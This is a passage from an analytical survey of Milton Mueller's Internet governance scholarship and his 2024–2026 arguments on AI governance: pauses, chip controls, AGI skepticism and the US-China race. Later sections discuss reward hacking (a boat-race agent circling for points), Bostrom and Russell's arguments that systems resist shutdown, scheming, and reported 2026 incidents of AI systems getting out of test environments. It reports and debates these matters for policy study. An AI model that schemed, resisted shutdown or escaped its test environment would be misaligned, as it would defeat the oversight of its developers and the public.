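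Senator Ted Cruz led the opposition in Congress, arguing that President Obama was handing the Internet to Russia and China, which would then censor it. Georgia Tech's *Don't Believe the Claims That the U.S. is Giving Away the Internet* (2016) quotes Mueller calling this "the opposite of the truth". The transfer gave other governments no control over ICANN and removed their best argument for demanding some. Cruz's side was in a minority in the Senate, and the contract ended in the autumn of 2016. On October 26 Lawrence Strickling, the Commerce Department official in charge, came to Georgia Tech as IGP's guest. Georgia Tech's *NTIA Chief Lawrence Strickling Speaks at Public Policy Forum* (2016) reports that he celebrated the fulfilment of a promise "nearly two decades" old.

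Mueller later told Georgia Tech that reversing the transfer would be legally difficult, would "totally discredit ICANN", and could lead other countries to abandon it. This partly answers Drezner. His theory allows for a great power to delegate the job, but the United States also gave up the means of taking it back.

### Fragmentation, sovereignty and cyberattacks

In *Will the Internet Fragment?* (2017), Mueller argued that the Internet was not breaking apart, as many people then believed. They pointed to China's filters, to laws that require companies to store data inside a country, and to governments' growing fear of cyberattacks. Mueller replied that computers behind China's filters still use the same protocols and addresses as everyone else's. He expected this to last, because any country that left the common system would lose too much. He saw instead "alignment", an effort by states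 to make the Internet fit their borders by treating it as a matter of national security, keeping data within their territory, and trying to bring its key resources under national control. Budnitsky (2017) read the book as a sharper version of the main theme of *Networks and States*. Mueller and his opponents differ partly over words, since intact protocols are of little use to someone who cannot open a foreign website. They also disagree about the future, because a government that cares enough about control may accept the losses that Mueller expects to deter it.

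His remedy was popular sovereignty in cyberspace, with Internet users as the people who govern. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Internet Fragmentation Exists*, he described it as displacing "specific pieces" of state authority over communication, and gave the new status of the domain name system as proof that this had begun. In *States, Governance, and Internet Fragmentation*, Richard Hill, a former ITU official, recommended Mueller's book to anyone serious about the subject, but considered it a tract for a utopian form of government and thought it underplayed the dominance of the United States. The domain name system is a narrow precedent because everyone benefits from having the single list of names that ICANN coordinates, while disputes about censorship or spying involve no such common interest.

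IGP tried to extend the model to cyberattacks. When one government accuses another of an attack, outsiders often have to take its word, and the accused can dismiss the charge as politics. Mueller, Karl Grindal, Kuerbis and Farzaneh Badiei argued in a 2019 article that better forensic techniques alone would not solve this problem. They wanted a new transnational institution with procedures and checks that would make its findings credible to all sides. The effort stalled. One likely reason is that intelligence agencies and security companies hold much of the best evidence, and an agency that shares it may reveal how it watches its opponents. A neutral body also has little to offer a government that would rather choose when to make an accusation. Unlike ICANN, which began with records that everyone already used, an attribution body would have to persuade others to share evidence and accept its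 findings.

Mueller gave his general argument in a journal article, "Against Sovereignty in Cyberspace" (2020). He put it as a dilemma in *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2020), a keynote for a conference at Leiden University. A sovereign state has the highest authority within its borders, and other states recognize this and stay out. No state can have that authority over a system they all share. If each insists on it anyway, the world moves towards either separate national networks, which he called digital islands, or one global sovereign that disempowers all the other states and most users.

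The dilemma is persuasive for a single global system like the root. It is less persuasive for a state that wants to regulate companies and cables on its own soil, which is all that many governments mean by digital sovereignty. In the Internet Governance Project's *The Debate on Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024), Mueller replied to a critic who had included the power to regulate global flows of information in the definition of sovereignty. He rejected the addition and noted that liberal states, "thankfully", have very little of that power. His reply describes liberal states fairly well, but it doesn't explain why other states should count as less sovereign.

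### "Declaring Independence in Cyberspace"

In *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace*, Mueller (2025) reexamined the whole struggle for control of ICANN. The title comes from John Perry Barlow's 1996 declaration that governments had no sovereignty over people online. People now often laugh at Barlow, and Mueller agrees that governments are still very powerful. But in 1997 the United States decided that the "global Internet community" should govern the Internet's names and numbers, and in 2016 that more or less happened. Mueller wanted to explain why it took so long.

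Mueller attributes continued US control to ICANN's lack of accountability. The board shut its elected critics out of decisions, and after it abolished the elections, ICANN offered many ways to participate instead, through working groups, review committees and comment periods. Few people trusted ICANN, so the US government felt unable to give up control, and other governments resented the United States for keeping it. The transfer of control and the reforms of ICANN could go ahead only after they were combined into a single package in 2014. Mueller now concedes that some early hopes for multistakeholder governance were naive. Participating takes time and money, so specialists and companies with something to gain do most of it.

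Mueller took part in much of this history, and his account unsurprisingly favors the side he was on, though it is also fairly critical of that side. He calls the ending only "moderately happy" and wonders whether the transition was a crowning achievement of "neoliberal globalization" or its last gasp. Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever* lists problems he sees in the independent ICANN: it makes policy slowly, it was late to respond to European privacy law, and the attempted sale of the .org registry raised doubts about its accountability and the influence of US jurisdiction.

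The best test of ICANN's independence so far came in 2022, when Ukraine asked it to remove Russia's domains after the Russian invasion. The Internet Governance Project urged ICANN not to let anyone use the root as a weapon, and ICANN refused Ukraine's request. Mueller sees this as evidence that independence protects the system from war and politics. The refusal is encouraging, and although ICANN might have done the same under American oversight, independence at least let it do so without appearing to act for the US government.

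The politics around it have moved the other way. Mueller told Hendrix that the United States had treated Internet governance as a security matter since about 2018, under both parties, with measures against Huawei and TikTok. Hendrix said that many countries now want more control over their technology, and mentioned EuroStack, a plan for European digital infrastructure. Mueller agreed. He said each protectionist measure provokes another, and that this will continue until people "discover how stupid this is". He expects the economic cost to change their minds, but does not say by when. He also said he did not know what should come next, since states cannot agree and private institutions have not shown that they can enforce strict rules.

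## The turn to AI governance, 2024–2026

The debate about artificial intelligence revived the old problem of governing a technology that many countries share and no single government controls. Mueller thought most people in the debate started from two mistakes. They treated "AI" as a new and separate thing that governments could regulate as such, and many feared it would become an all-powerful machine beyond human control.

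In May 2024 the Internet Governance Project (IGP) published Mueller's white paper *The Myth of AGI*, on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical machine intelligence that could match or exceed people at most tasks. He followed it in July with a conference draft, *Rethinking AI Governance*. *Telecommunications Policy* published a fuller version of its argument in 2025 as "It's Just Distributed Computing". In December 2025 the *Journal of Cyber Policy* published his article "Artificial General Intelligence".

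### The digital ecosystem

Mueller's "digital ecosystem" is the worldwide system of computing devices, networks, data and software. Machine learning applications, which find patterns in data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, need all four. In a spam filter, for example, users supply the data by marking messages as junk. Software works out which words and senders are typical of junk, computers in a data centre do the calculations, and a network delivers the new mail. A chatbot needs much more of all four.

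The draft traces the idea of intelligent machines back to the computing of the 1940s and ties each later advance to improvements in all four parts. The 2025 paper makes the historical argument through three short case studies of large machine learning applications that have existed since the rise of the Internet. Mueller finds that these applications provoked the same worries people now have about AI. Spam filters, for example, scan private mail and sometimes block lawful speech.

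In the draft, Mueller claimed that AI doesn't exist. He admitted that this "may seem tendentious and exaggerated", but thought it allowed a better view of the problem. He softened the claim in the published paper, calling AI a "general functionality of distributed computing", meaning something that networked computers working together have always been able to do to some degree.

The history is persuasive, but it doesn't settle whether AI needs new rules. Existing institutions can become inadequate for an old technology, as they did for domain names in the 1990s. Mueller's case therefore depends more on what general rules for AI would have to control.

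### Why he rejects general controls

Mueller examines five proposals to govern AI and identifies which of the ecosystem's four parts each would have to reach. He concludes that real control over AI requires control over all four, or "total control of distributed computing".

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with dangers from advanced technology, published an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. In a passage that the Internet Governance Project later quoted, Mueller replied that a pause would need every government and every computer firm to take part. He doubted that the United States, Israel, China, the European Union, Russia and India would trust one another enough to stop, or would open their best hardware and software to foreign inspectors. He argued that each would have a strong incentive to cheat, and that inspectors might catch a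 cheating government but nobody could force a large one to comply. A pause that did work, in his view, would mean "systematic surveillance and control" of computing worldwide.

This argument depends on what each government wants most. If the United States and China would each rather race whatever the other does, inspection is useless. But if each would prefer to pause as long as the other pauses too, the main thing they lack is trust, and inspection can supply some of it. Mueller assumes something close to the first case. He may well be right about governments in 2025, but they could change their minds if they came to believe the race endangered them.

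Another proposal is to control computing power. Lennart Heim, a researcher who specialises in the subject, defended it in October 2024 at an IGP workshop called "Does AI Need Governance?", arguing that control over where the world's computing power goes would let a central authority influence which AI systems people build. A paper he co-wrote earlier that year, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave practical reasons: chips are physical objects that inspectors can find and count, sellers can refuse to supply them, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones.

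The Internet Governance Project (2024) replied in its summary of the workshop that computing power had grown exponentially for more than 50 years and that "until recently, we all considered that a good thing". This doesn't answer Heim, because chips could still be the easiest place to apply control even if that growth was good.

In a 2026 post, the Internet Governance Project (IGP) makes a better objection, that American export controls on chips seem to have strengthened China's resolve to make its own. Chinese companies also publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mueller had raised this difficulty in 2025, when he told Hendrix that people might not want the Chinese model DeepSeek in their country, but "it's here and it's spreading because it's open source". Still, chip controls act on one part of the ecosystem and leave the other three mostly alone. They may slow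 a rival without stopping it, and "total control" is too strong a term for a policy that aims only at delay.

Mueller objects to general AI rules because he thinks the applications are too varied for one set of rules. He would regulate each application separately, often under existing laws. Georgia Tech gives two of his examples: copyright law can deal with companies that copy material from the Internet to train a system, and drug regulators and doctors can oversee AI in medicine. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, supported part of this view at the workshop, arguing that safety is not a property of a model because the dangers depend on how people use it and who is affected.

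Looking at one application at a time also makes claims about harm easier to check. In a study that Brenden Kuerbis presented at the same workshop, Seungtae Han examined more than 600 instances of disinformation about the Fukushima and Zaporizhzhia nuclear emergencies. Han found no evidence that governments had used generative AI to write their propaganda, and traditional media remained their preferred channel. The study is useful evidence against a common fear, although it covers one subject and early tools.

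The approach works less well when thousands of applications run on the same model. A hospital regulator and a bank regulator may both discover a fault that only the model's developer can repair, and some dangers fall outside every regulator's field. IGP acknowledges that the ability of Anthropic's model Claude to find weaknesses in software poses "real cybersecurity risks" to every software user. Rules for medicine or banking would not address the source of that risk.

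Mueller's view of what governments can do was tested in June 2026. On June 12 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the ban on June 30. Much as Goldsmith and Wu would have predicted, a government had stopped a leading AI system within days by giving an order to one company, without controlling the whole ecosystem. But the order was crude enough to cut off the Americans it was supposed to favor, and it did not affect models that people had already downloaded from elsewhere.

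### Is general intelligence an illusion?

In his articles on AGI, Mueller aims to rebut the main argument for accepting such drastic controls. According to the Internet Governance Project's 2024 summary, he alleges three connected fallacies: that a machine can have general intelligence, that it would have human-like motives, and that superior calculation would give it unlimited power.

His best argument against general machine intelligence is that machines need a clear criterion of success. A program can learn chess because every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and its developers can adjust it towards more wins. Nobody can define a similar measure for general intelligence, and people do not agree on what human intelligence is.

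But training on a narrow criterion can produce broad abilities. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of a text, which is a very clear criterion, and the resulting model can translate, write programs and answer questions about law. Further training improves particular skills. AGI in the ordinary sense requires only that one system do most tasks well, which does not depend on a single score for intelligence.

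AI's mathematical results of 2026 fit Mueller's view better than they may seem to. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was proved with AI in November. That month OpenAI also released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, where many researchers had expected 2. Multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers therefore takes about *n*^2.25 operations, as Andreas Maier explained in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Mathematics has an exceptionally clear criterion of success, because a proof is either valid or not, and a computer can check every step of a fully formal one. The proofs therefore do not show that machines can manage without a criterion, though they do show that a task with one need not be easy or routine.

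OpenAI's November 2026 report on its own research, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, is a harder test of Mueller's argument. The company estimated that in October its agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, completed without help 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of tasks writing code to serve models to users. If unclear criteria were the main obstacle, one might expect the reverse, since engineers can test whether code works, while deciding whether a training run looks healthy takes some judgment. Mueller can fairly answer that people still chose the tasks and decided what counted as success. His criterion describes a real limit on how developers train these systems, but it is a poor guide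 to which jobs the systems will be able to do.

It also gives little reassurance about safety. An attempt to break into a computer has a clear criterion of success too.

### Motives and power

The second alleged fallacy is anthropomorphism, which means attributing human desires and an instinct for self-preservation to machines. Mueller argues that people always give an AI system its goal, and that when it seems to disobey, the instructions are at fault. Georgia Tech describes his example of a boat-racing video game in which a program scored more points by going in circles than it could by winning the race. Its designers had rewarded points when they wanted victories, and they could correct the reward. Mueller compares the program's behavior to that of an industry that finds ways to obey the letter of a regulation and still do harm.

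Researchers who fear loss of control mostly accept the example but draw a different lesson from it. They do not think a machine needs an instinct for survival to resist being switched off. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a capable system with almost any final goal would have reasons to stay in operation and acquire resources, because both help it reach that goal. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if someone switches it off. On this view, a badly chosen reward is dangerous in a system clever enough to notice that its designers are about to correct it.

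Mueller's confidence in correction therefore depends on people noticing the fault in time. The main worry is "scheming", in which a system hides that it is pursuing a goal its developers did not intend. Mueller stated in the 2025 article that scheming had not appeared in production systems. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) describes incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026. These incidents do not strictly refute Mueller, because they involved systems that got out of test environments, but they make his statement much less comforting.

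Some of the people closest to the technology are much more worried than Mueller. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Mueller told Georgia Tech that computer scientists "often aren't good judges of the social and political implications of technology". That is a reasonable caution about their forecasts for society, but it applies less to whether a model will conceal what it is doing, a technical question they study directly.

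Mueller's argument is strongest on the third alleged fallacy, omnipotence. Intelligence alone does not give anyone control of physical resources or social institutions. People supply the electricity, repairs and new parts that a data centre needs. To take over, a machine would need robots or human helpers as well as good plans, and it would meet resistance from property owners and from governments with police and armies. Some stories about superintelligence do not explain how a machine would get this help or overcome this resistance.

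But an AI system need not be omnipotent to escape human control. It could do great damage with stolen passwords and rented computers, and people may willingly give it authority because it costs less or works faster than they do. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described a danger of this kind to the UN Security Council in September 2026, warning that AI may move "so fast that people can no longer follow" (Hendrix, 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*). Mueller's argument about power supplies and robots does not address this danger.

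In October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing unintended goals was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR's assessment supports Mueller's view that catastrophe was not imminent, but not his claim that belief in the danger rests on a conceptual mistake, since a risk that is low because of limited capabilities may rise as those capabilities grow.

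### The pause and the race

IGP applied these arguments to current events in a series of posts in 2026. Two of the most substantial posts are unsigned, so they are best read as the group's position, though they follow Mueller's papers closely.

The first post answered a statement by Anthropic on June 4. Anthropic was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and thought it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development. IGP began by noting that humanity had survived the three years since the 2023 letter. This is weak evidence, because most people who fear extinction expected it later, if at all. The rest of the post is better. Anthropic proposed research on ways to verify a pause, and IGP replied, from experience with its cyber attribution plan, that knowing what to build is easier than getting rival states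 to commit to an institution that may put them at a disadvantage.

IGP was more worried about the growing ties between AI companies and national security agencies. Two days before Anthropic's statement, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary programme in which companies would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. A classified process would determine which models were covered. IGP compared this to how the US government classified encryption as a weapon in the 1970s and then spent decades trying to keep strong encryption from civilians. It feared that Anthropic's talk of danger would encourage Washington to treat AI as a weapon too. The ban on foreign users ten days after the order made this fear look well founded.

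In the second post, the Internet Governance Project (2026) argued that two incompatible stories had been driving policy. In one, AI may escape control, so the world must slow down together. In the other, the United States is racing China and must speed up. IGP thought the government and the leading companies were trying to believe both. Its main example was *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. IGP objected that such an effort would need China, while Anthropic wanted to deny China advanced chips and accused Chinese firms of copying its models.

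The charge of incoherence goes too far. The United States negotiated limits on nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union while restricting technology exports to the Soviet bloc, and a government may hope that holding an advantage will get its rival to negotiate. IGP also writes that Anthropic signed the letter, but by its own description the signatories were 1,324 employees of AI companies, who may not share their employers' views on chips. But IGP is right that each new restriction makes the necessary cooperation harder to get.

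Hendrix (2026), in *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*, reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on September 12. That weekend, the leaders of three of the biggest AI firms seemed to agree that development should slow down. Palfrey (2026), in *Holding up more voices in this big week*, welcomed this but noted that the leaders had offered only words, and that their companies had a record of charging ahead. The change of tone is some evidence against the assumption that every firm just wants to race, but it did not produce the inspectors or penalties that Mueller had said a pause would need.

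IGP offered a third narrative, in which digitization proceeds "under market constraints". In this account, AI is one product of a digital economy that China and the United States share, buyers choose from both countries, and costs and revenues constrain companies as in any other industry. IGP called this narrative less ideological, but it recognisably reflects the liberalism of Mueller's earlier work. Its weak point is harm to people outside the sale, because a company buying an AI system can judge its price and quality, but people attacked with that system had no part in the purchase. Mueller's rules for each application are supposed to protect them, but IGP says little in the post about what those rules should be.

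"AI governance is, after all, just like Internet governance," IGP concluded. Konstantinos Komaitis, another veteran of Internet policy, argued in October 2026 for a distributed network of AI institutions. Both approaches avoid placing AI under one world authority, but Komaitis would build institutions specifically for AI, whereas Mueller denies that AI is a single object for institutions to govern. Mueller's *Networks and States* distinguishes designed organisations from loose clusters. A loose cluster of AI institutions could share information and set examples, but if its members had to enforce limits on a reluctant government or company, they would face the same commitment problem that Mueller found in the moratorium.
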